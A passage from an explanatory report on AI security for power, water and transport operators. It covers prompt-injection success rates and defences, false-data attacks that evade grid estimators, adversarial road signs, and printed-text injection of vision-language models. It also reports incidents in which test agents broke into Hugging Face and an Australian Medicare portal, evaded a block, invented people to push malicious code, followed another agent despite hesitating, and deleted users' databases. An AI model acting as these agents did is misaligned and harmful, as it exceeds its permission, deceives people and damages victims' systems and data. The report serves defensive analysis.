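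The competition's average of about 3% is the wrong value for *q*, because the text that spreads has already worked once. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. A company that runs all its agents on one model could therefore have a high *q*. But the calculation assumes that each agent passes on the hostile text intact. An agent that sends its neighbour only a part number and a quantity would not pass on the attack.

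Evidence on how to stop these attacks is limited. Truong-Le and colleagues seldom found strong protection, even where researchers had tested a safeguard against a particular attack on agents.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

The easiest defence is to change the text the model receives. Developers can mark the trusted parts and tell the model to focus on them, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted material. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat both methods more than 95% of the time with an automated search that adapted to the defence. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on marking and 178 on repetition. These methods take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason not to use them against careless attackers, but they can't protect an agent that controls payments or pumps.

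Published defences of other kinds have also done badly against attackers who adapt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies. In one, attackers beat all eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. In the other, by Nasr and colleagues, success rates against 12 defences exceeded 90%. Attackers in such studies often know more about the defence than a criminal would. Adapting helped attackers less, but still substantially, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), where they could only watch the agent's actions and revise their text. On a small Qwen model, the best attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when attackers adapted them.

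**Training the model** to resist injection has probably done the most to reduce success rates, and the developer bears the cost. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues retried succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. But training works best against attacks that resemble its examples. SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained specifically against injection, was easier to hijack in the competition than the Claude and GPT models. Letting a model reason before it acts takes more computing and has mixed effects. It reduced Shade's success rate against Opus 5 on graphical interfaces from 3.6% to 0.2%, but in coding, the newer Shade succeeded slightly more often when Opus 5 reasoned.

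**Input filters** cut the newer Shade's success against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8% of attempts, but they did much less to stop a persistent attacker. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, Shade succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios without the filter and 36 with it. A filter could also delay a repair by mistakenly discarding a genuine fault report because it contains instructions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade in practice. It recommends relying on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where the text came from.

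Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards combine an input filter with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. In 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 2.6% of attempts without the safeguards. A result of zero in 110 scenarios still leaves open the possibility that an attacker could succeed in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios. The testers also developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the filters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of defences for web agents as still limited in scope.

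**Checks in ordinary code** don't depend on a language model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets from their instructions. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are unusually easy to check for because the program can be told what to look for, but no simple rule can determine whether the maintenance agent should have closed a particular work order.

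**Limiting what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text** addresses that problem. The water company could have a model with no tools read the supplier's manual and return only the inspection interval, as a number between one and 36 months. The agent that manages work orders would receive only that number, so hostile instructions in the manual would not reach a model that could act on them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because attacks transfer so widely between models.

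An agent limited in this way is less flexible. It could not notice a safety warning elsewhere in the manual and order the recommended replacement part. An engineer would have to do that, or somebody would have to foresee the need and add another field to the form. The design also doesn't ensure that the number is correct. An attacker could still change the interval from three months to 30, so the company would need a separate check on values that affect safety.

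### Solving the problem or containing it

Attack success rates have fallen quickly, which gives some reason for optimism. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in July that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browser agents, because no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios, though that result applied to Anthropic's own software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed to it directly but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a utility's agent.

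OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier goes further and calls prevention "impossible in the general case", though he accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader of his blog objected that the paper he cited for this was about jailbreaks, in which users talk a model into breaking its own rules, and that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. The objection is fair, because current models are vulnerable due to how they are built, which does not prove that every possible model must be vulnerable. But operators are buying current models, and a stronger version of Shade raised the success rate of attacks against one of them from 3% to 91%.

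For now, both positions lead to much the same precautions for the maintenance agent. They would differ on an agent that reads suppliers' documents and also controls pumps. An optimist might allow it once the measured success rate of attacks was low enough. Someone who thinks injection can only be contained would keep the two jobs separate even if that rate were very low, because it covers only the attacks that testers have already tried.

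## Studies of false sensor readings and altered images

Many of the models in power networks and vehicles take measurements or camera images as input, not documents. An attacker can't give a fault detector written instructions but may be able to cause errors by altering its input, often with an adversarial example. This is an input *x* altered by a change Δ*x*, no larger than some limit *ε*, that makes the model's output *f*(*x* + Δ*x*) wrong.

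Small changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect on its output because the model adds up many inputs. Suppose a simple model gives equal weight to 10,000 pixels, and each pixel can change by *ε*. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 100*ε*, but changes that are all in the same direction move it by 10,000*ε*. A model that stays accurate under random noise may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

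The attacker also has to get the false data to the model. In a power network, that usually means breaking into meters or the computers that collect their readings, while on a road a printed sign may be enough.

### State estimation

Grid operators can't measure everything, and some of their meters are always slightly wrong. Control centres therefore use state estimation, in which software finds the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings. The readings overlap, so bad ones tend to stand out. If meters show 100 megawatts entering a substation and two lines each carrying 60 away, at least one meter is wrong. A common test calculates

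*r* = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖,

where *z* is the list of readings, *x̂* is the estimated condition of the grid, and *H* is a model that predicts what the meters should show in that condition. If *r* is above a threshold, the software looks for the readings that fit worst and removes them.

This test checks whether the readings agree with one another, not whether they are true. In *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that an attacker can evade it with several false readings that together fit another physically possible condition of the grid. In that case *r* does not rise, and the operator sees a false picture without any warning. The result doesn't depend on AI, but any model that takes its data from the estimator will receive the same false picture.

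In a longer version of their paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a grid with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In most cases, an attacker had to tamper with only 10 of the 1,122 meters to put a chosen error into one estimated value. However, the attacker also had to know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected failures. Normally only the control centre has this information. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. The calculations also used simplified equations that are less accurate for large grids.

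The more accurate equations do not remove the weakness. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues used them on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026). On both grids, an attacker with complete knowledge could use false readings to shift one estimated voltage angle, which helps determine how power flows, by about four degrees without triggering an alarm. Attackers with incomplete knowledge did much worse. On the smaller grid, they were easier to catch than someone who crudely changed a single value, because they altered many readings and the changes were inconsistent with one another.

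*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) reports simulated attacks that evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time on average, and the standard tests about as often. The attacker had limited knowledge of the grid but had to control some of the sensors.

### From a false picture to an overloaded line

Misleading an operator is much easier than causing physical damage. Large grids normally run under the *N*−1 rule, which requires them to stay within their limits if any single line or generator fails, so most lines have spare capacity. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much protection the rule gives on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the system, including the software the control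 centre uses to decide how much each power station should generate.

Even this attacker could not overload a line while the rest of the grid was working. Chu and colleagues then looked at 25 lines and transformers that would come close to their limits if a particular other line failed. The attacker could push eight of them over the limit, but only if that failure happened. Most of the overloads were below 10%, and a line takes time to heat up before it disconnects, so operators might fix the original failure first. One attack required control of the measurements in almost half the grid, compared with the ten meters that were enough to distort a single estimate.

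The false readings removed a safety margin without anyone knowing. In one case, the control centre's software indicated that the grid could survive any single failure, when one particular failure would have loaded a line to 112% of its limit. But Chu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can cause failures at will could disconnect several lines instead. Intruders in Ukraine did something similar in 2015 when they opened breakers by remote control.

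### Detectors that learn

Researchers have trained models to catch false data that the standard test misses, but the way they test these models often makes them look better than they are. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on recordings of normal operation and five types of attack, cut into half-second pieces. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The detector scored 0.96 when they shuffled the pieces before dividing them into training and test data, which put nearly identical neighbouring pieces in both sets. When they trained it on earlier recordings and tested it on later ones, it averaged 0.88, with a worst result of 0.77. Four other types of model also scored lower when tested this way. A utility can only use a detector on data recorded after its training, so the lower scores are the relevant ones.

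A detector also can't find attacks that don't show up in the data it reads. On real control traffic, a detector that read only message headers caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages. It caught only 11% to 35% of attacks that falsified values, because the values are in the message body. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, enough for staff to start ignoring it.

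Cross-checking network traffic against the physics of the grid partly closed this gap. In the 14-bus simulation, the combined detector caught every type of attack except coordinated false readings, which it flagged no more often than normal data. Those readings were consistent with one another and the traffic looked ordinary, so the cross-check found no mismatch.

Hoque and colleagues had more success by comparing the grid's estimated condition with the usual patterns as demand rises and falls. On the 14-bus grid, this check caught all 50 attacks that introduced the error very slowly, while a check for unexpected changes over time caught only 10%. On the 118-bus grid, the two checks caught 48% and 14%. The drop from 100% to 48% matters because real transmission grids can have thousands of buses.

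### Controllers and forecasts

A false reading is more dangerous when a model acts on it directly. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a model to run batteries, solar inverters and other devices on a simulated local power network with 123 buses. They falsified its voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal voltage. Over 50 simulated days, the number of times a voltage went more than 5% above or below normal rose from 650 to 5,437.

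Adversarial training, in which developers include falsified inputs in the training data, reduced the number of voltage violations to zero, but only when the training included the stronger of two attack methods. A controller trained on the weaker method still had 257 violations against the stronger one. Both attacks assumed that the attacker knew the controller's inner workings, which few outsiders would. The test counted voltages outside the limits, not damaged equipment or customers without power. Real networks also have protective devices that disconnect equipment whatever the controller does.

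Poor data can lead AI models to make worse decisions even without an attacker. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested how well five fairly small language models could restore power after faults on simulated local networks. On a scale where 0 matches the best known plan and 1 is no better than doing nothing, the models averaged 0.06 to 0.10 with accurate reports and 0.09 to 0.17 with the least reliable ones. At least half of each model's attempts matched the best known plan, but its worst attempts achieved little or nothing. When reports were noisy, idealised conventional software outperformed all five language models.

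A separate program checked the models' switching decisions against the laws of physics before they took effect. It blocked 15,706 actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. This is good evidence for putting such a check between an agent and a switch. However, the program had access to the true condition of the simulated grid. On a real grid, it would have to rely on measurements that an attacker might also have falsified.

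In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied factories that save money by running when electricity is cheap. They falsified the inputs to a model that predicts German electricity prices. When the changes were hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings. The direction of the changes mattered more than their size, because a forecast can be quite wrong about prices and still identify the cheapest hours.

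A weather forecast can affect many companies at once. Grid operators, for example, use forecasts to plan for storms and to predict wind and solar output. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that falsified observations can change the extreme-weather forecasts of AI models such as GenCast while the data as a whole still looks statistically normal. Operators could check an AI forecast against one from a conventional model, but both may start from many of the same observations.

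Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, tried repairing altered meter data so that demand forecasts could continue during an attack. Their detector achieved an F1 score above 0.91 on every combination of dataset and attack, and in the best case the repair removed 83% of the error in the data. The whole process took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16 they allowed for local control centres. They also had a language model search equipment logs for signs of attack, and it found 78% of the periods that contained an attack. The design leaves the final judgement to a person.

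### Road signs

Researchers have made stickers and posters that hide a road sign from an image-recognition model or make it detect one that isn't there. Most tested them on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several of the methods for hiding signs on four car models from leading brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies. A few attacks may still be dangerous, because they worked every time on a particular car.

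This is partly because the cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they pass it. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to recognise a stop sign, and a sticker makes each one fail 90% of the time. The sticker would hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The same memory makes fake signs more effective, because the car needs to recognise a fake only once. A fake that works 10% of the time on each of ten chances would work at least once in 65% of approaches. The tests on real cars covered only hidden signs, so they provide little evidence about fake ones.

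An attentive driver can also correct the car. Driverless taxis lack that protection, but they can compare camera images with a stored map.

### Models that obey text in a scene

Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can read a sign and treat it as an instruction, so a printed sign can be a form of indirect prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs in edited pictures, in simulated flight and with a small robot vehicle. In the robot test, the model was supposed to stop for another vehicle, but a printed sign carried an instruction to proceed. The table shows how often the models made the choice the attacker wanted.

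| Test | Type | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving decisions, GPT-4o | Edited pictures | 2% | 82% |
| Driving decisions, InternVL | Edited pictures | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing on an unsafe roof | Simulated flight | 0% | 92% |
| Robot vehicle, GPT-4o | Printed sign | 4% | 88% |
| Robot vehicle, InternVL | Printed sign | 17% | 54% |

InternVL, an open-weight model, often made the wrong driving decision without any attack, so the sign accounted for much less than the full 51%. GPT-4o identified the risk of a crash if the robot moved forward, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Both models are now old, and the robot test took place indoors at low speed.

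Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less information than earlier studies had. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, they assumed that the attacker could not see the user's request or experiment on the target system. Printed text still misled ten models in 70% to 98% of simulated tests, and worked more than 80% of the time on a ground vehicle with a camera. Ling and colleagues note that such models are generally too slow for the safety-critical parts of driving. For now, the models mostly describe scenes or support other software, which limits the harm printed text could do.

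Vehicles have to obey some signs, so ignoring all text would be unsafe. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes an unprotected model that turned right because of an advertisement in an edited street scene. It also ignored a "Road Closed" sign when told to drive forward. The proposed defence compares the text with the rest of the scene. In a drone test, it rejected a message about a landing site because there were people on the roof. This check is most useful when the camera can see the danger, and would help less with a false detour sign on an empty road.

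### False satellite positions

Satellite positioning signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can override them with false ones. In an authorised experiment in 2013, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys did this to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The crew saw a drift that wasn't happening, corrected for it, and steered the yacht off course. The test used a real vessel but no AI, so it can't show how a driverless vehicle would respond.

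A car can compare its satellite position with its wheel speed, motion sensors and camera images, none of which depend on the satellite signal. It could easily reject a sudden jump of 100 metres, but a gradual error is harder to detect because motion sensors also drift. If the car uses satellite positions to correct that drift, it could accept the false position. As with the grid, a second source is useful only if the attacker can't influence it and the software gives it enough weight.

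### Fraud detection and trading

A fraudster can influence a bank's fraud detector without breaking into the bank, because the detector assesses payments that the fraudster makes. But the fraudster controls only some of the information the detector uses. A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount and time of a purchase but can't change how long the customer has had the account. *FraudBench* (2026) argues that researchers therefore can't simply reuse tests designed for images. Many banks also use decision trees instead of neural networks, so a test restricted to neural networks would miss many of the detectors in use.

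There is little evidence on these attacks. *FraudBench* finds that earlier fraud benchmarks mostly measured ordinary accuracy or privacy, and *Foe for Fraud* (2025), which tested altered inputs on card-fraud detection models, also describes a lack of research. Tests on past transactions leave out many of a bank's other protections, such as spending limits, investigators and customers who report payments they did not make. These may still stop an altered payment that gets past the model, or help the bank recover the money.

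Some evidence on trading comes from electricity markets. Kortmann and Cramer describe an earlier study of their own as the first to cover attacks on flexible factories and on batteries used to buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. They found that falsified inputs could cause significant losses for the factories even when the attacker did not know how the models worked. These results are not a substitute for tests on models that trade shares or currencies, because the data and markets differ.

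An attacker who broke into a share-trading model's data feed could give the model false prices, but a firm with a second, independent feed could notice the mismatch. A trader can also mislead other firms' models by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts them, which regulators ban as market manipulation. A second feed would not expose this, because the orders are real and appear in both feeds.

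## Incidents in which AI systems were attacked or overstepped their limits

Outside the laboratory, attackers have targeted AI products and their suppliers, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. No power, water or transport company appears as a victim in the public notices about these incidents, but these companies may well use the same products, and the notices seldom list affected customers.

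### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, files, chat messages and internal documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an email from a stranger could make it leak this data without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, was a case of indirect prompt injection, with Copilot as the confused deputy.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The researchers had reported the flaw privately, and it became public only in June, after the fix. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) credits this sequence with preventing harm.

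There is no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). This conclusion depends heavily on Microsoft's own records, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's computers and customers can see only part of what it does. An attacker could have used the flaw to steal network plans or engineering files from a utility that used Copilot before the fix, but not to control equipment.

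### Compromised suppliers, fake models and add-ons

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, but attackers have exploited the ordinary software that AI companies rely on. On 31 March 2026, a group believed to be linked to North Korea compromised Axios, a widely used programming library. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026), an automated process at OpenAI then downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that apps such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex come from OpenAI.

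An attacker with the certificate could have passed off a fake version of Codex as genuine, and an engineer who installed it might have exposed a utility's code and passwords. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had altered its software or accessed its users' data. It renewed its certificates and required Mac users to update their apps. Axios contains no AI, so an operator looking only for AI-specific weaknesses would have missed this route.

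An earlier supplier breach, at the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025, exposed the names, email addresses and account details of some people who build software on OpenAI's models. OpenAI warned those affected to watch for convincing fraudulent emails, the kind that began the Ukrainian intrusion of 2015.

Attackers have also imitated AI products. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, hosted a fake copy of an OpenAI model. The fake's files included a program that stole data from Windows computers. Hive Security (2026) reports that the fake became the site's top trending item within 18 hours, with more than 244,000 downloads. Hugging Face disabled it after researchers disclosed what it did.

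The number of victims is unknown and could be far below 244,000. Automated systems download many popular models without running them, and attackers may inflate the download count to climb the rankings. Taking down the page didn't help people who had already run the program. They still needed to clean their computers and change any passwords stored on them. Ordinary malware and a copied description were enough to carry out the attack without poisoning a model's weights.

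Add-ons, which give an agent new tools or instructions, carry a similar risk. Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026), summarising a Cisco report, mentions an email add-on that copied every outgoing message to an attacker's server. If the water company's maintenance agent had used it, the attacker would have read its parts orders and crew schedules while the agent kept working normally. Removing the add-on would stop the copying but would not recover the messages already taken. This single case does not establish how common malicious add-ons are.

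Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish add-ons that cause harm through program code from those that cause harm through instructions to the agent. This matters to buyers because a malware scanner may recognise the harmful code, while hostile instructions can look like ordinary documentation.

### Agents that broke in without an attacker

In July 2026, AI agents caused a much more serious intrusion at Hugging Face, with no outside attacker behind it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards off, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026). They reached internal datasets and credentials, so Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace keys. Hugging Face closed the flaws, and OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring.

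Tasks that may have been impossible seem to have contributed to the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, so ordinary ChatGPT users probably face much less risk than the incident suggests. But a utility that builds its own agent on such a model would not automatically get all of those protections.

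A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access for a hard task, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped the test within an hour of the first alert and has since begun tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

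If the maintainer had accepted the code, everyone who used the project could have been exposed, much as OpenAI was through Axios. AISI can't yet say whether the agent knew that the people it was deceiving were real.

In another test, run by Irregular, the model attacked a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that an invented target had the same name as the real site, and that the testers had accidentally connected the test to the internet. Better instructions about permission would not have helped much, because the model apparently thought it had permission.

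In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. When a government website blocked its access to data, the agent found another way in and retrieved non-public information, but no personal information, from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

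Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive". The delay in reporting the breach caused as much anger as the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
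| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more facts first, but now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. The government was slow too, as the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

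These four incidents happened in training or testing, but agents have also deleted customers' data. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Such data loss is probably the more relevant danger for an operator, because its agents would work on its own records with permissions its staff had granted.

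### What a victim can tell

Server logs seldom show why an intruder acted. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. The company referred to an attacker and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI's security system raised its alert only on 19 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI made the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion only when it contacted the company about exposed credentials.

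The Australian government was also not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing, 12 days after the first email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent's interest in spending on medicines.

In either case, a victim first removes the intruder, closes the flaw, replaces the stolen credentials and finds out what was taken. During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack material. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

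After that, the remedies differ. A criminal group won't hand over its records, and it can replace a server that has been blocked. OpenAI, by contrast, could shut down the agents, explain what they had done, disclose the flaws they had found and change how it trains and tests its models. A victim of a runaway test can therefore learn much more than a victim of a crime, if the company responsible notices and comes forward.

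The same distinction applies to an operator's own agent. Suppose the water company finds that its maintenance agent has closed an inspection that nobody carried out. If a hostile instruction in a supplier's manual caused this, the company has to remove the manual, clean the agent's memory and warn the supplier's other customers. If the agent was only following an instruction to reduce the number of overdue inspections, the company has to rewrite that goal. The work-order log would look the same in both cases, so investigators need a record of what the agent had read. Removing the agent's ability to close inspections would help in either case.

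Some incidents have features of both an attack on an AI system and an AI system overstepping its limits. At Hugging Face, one agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to proceed, then went ahead because another agent told it to. Although no outsider wrote that message, it worked much like a prompt injection.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended harm. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A lack of intent is a reason not to treat OpenAI as a criminal gang, but it does not excuse ignoring an alarm. OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).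 Staff had already seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May.

The operators of the exposed systems may share the blame. The agents also used computers hosted by Modal, a cloud company. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal says that one of its customers had published a service that anyone on the internet could use, and that its own platform was not compromised. In Australia, Marles conceded that the data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence". Operators need to fix exposed systems whether a criminal or a test agent finds them first.

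### One in eight AI breaches

In March 2026, HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security for AI systems, announced that one in eight reported AI breaches was linked to agents. The figure comes from a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for the report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (HiddenLayer, 2026), refers to research from more than 500 security professionals.

HiddenLayer's public summaries do not define "breach", so respondents might have counted a leaked chatbot conversation, a stolen model or an agent that deleted the wrong file. The source they cited most often, at 35%, was malware hidden in public collections of models and code. Many of the reported breaches may therefore have been ordinary malware infections that arrived with an AI download.

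The figure could also be based on very few cases. In the survey, 31% of the organisations did not know whether they had had an AI breach in the past year. If 80 of the 250 reported one breach each, one in eight would be ten breaches. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 7% to 22%, even if the respondents were a random sample of companies.

Unnoticed breaches could make agents' share of known breaches too low or too high. Suppose that 800 breaches happened and 200 of them, or one in four, involved agents. If companies noticed 50 of those 200 and 350 of the other 600, agents would account for only 50 of the 400 known breaches, or one in eight. The share could also be too high, because an agent that wipes a database gets more attention than a slow leak from a chatbot.

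Even an accurate figure for the share of breaches involving agents would not show whether agents are riskier than other AI, because that also depends on what share of the AI systems in use are agents. If agents made up 5% of those systems, one in eight breaches would be two and a half times their share, but if they made up 25%, it would be only half.

Figures from other surveys are hard to compare with HiddenLayer's. The headline on Intelligibberish's article says that 88% of companies report incidents with agents or AI. In HiddenLayer's survey, at most 69% of organisations could have reported a breach, since the rest did not know whether they had had one. The most likely explanation for the difference is that "incident" covers much more than "breach".

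### Counts from developers and public registers

OpenAI's counts are based on better evidence, because it can search the records of its models' activity. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Three weeks later, its public disclosure page listed 19 incidents. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first counts organisations and the second counts events that OpenAI chose to describe.

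Not all of the organisations that OpenAI notified suffered a break-in. The notifications also cover "agent spam", in which agents post unwanted material on other people's sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI notifies organisations first if its models disrupted their services or may have bypassed their security.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. A chart by date of disclosure would misleadingly show a surge in the autumn, after OpenAI had begun searching old records. The incidents include an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, and another that used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something.

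AISI's case can be counted as one incident, ten test runs or 19 unauthorised actions, so a total can vary widely with the unit chosen. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the ratio is poor evidence of which model is more likely to misbehave.

Public registers rely mainly on what others have disclosed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to identify incidents from news articles. It counted the deleted databases because harm had occurred and the AI had played a pivotal part. EchoLeak exposed far more companies but would probably not qualify by that test, since it is not known to have harmed anyone. A count of security flaws would include EchoLeak but not the deletions.

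Such registers omit incidents that companies don't disclose. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding reports of breaches because they feared a backlash, while 85% supported mandatory disclosure. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

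OpenAI had an interest in saying that there was a gap in the rules for reporting incidents, but the gap is real. Under the European Union's code for AI developers, companies report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits none of the code's categories. An agent that went through a utility's files without damaging anything might not fit them either.

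## Defences and legal duties, and the evidence behind them

Security agencies want operators to defend against AI-run attacks mostly with measures the agencies recommended before AI. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division told CyberScoop, a security news site, that attacks still follow the same basic steps but happen much faster. In the incidents of 2026, agents mostly used stolen passwords and known flaws, which supports this view. Advice on operators' own AI is newer and depends much more on expert judgement.

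### Keeping out attackers who use AI

In its November alert, CISA asks operators to take systems off the internet where they can, since an agent scanning the internet can't attack a machine it can't reach. A 2025 survey by the training institute SANS supports this advice. Half of the reported incidents began with unauthorised external access, according to a summary by the security company Insane Cyber. But some equipment has to be reachable from the internet. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 24% of incidents in the 2026 survey involved an exploited firewall or similar device at the edge of the network.

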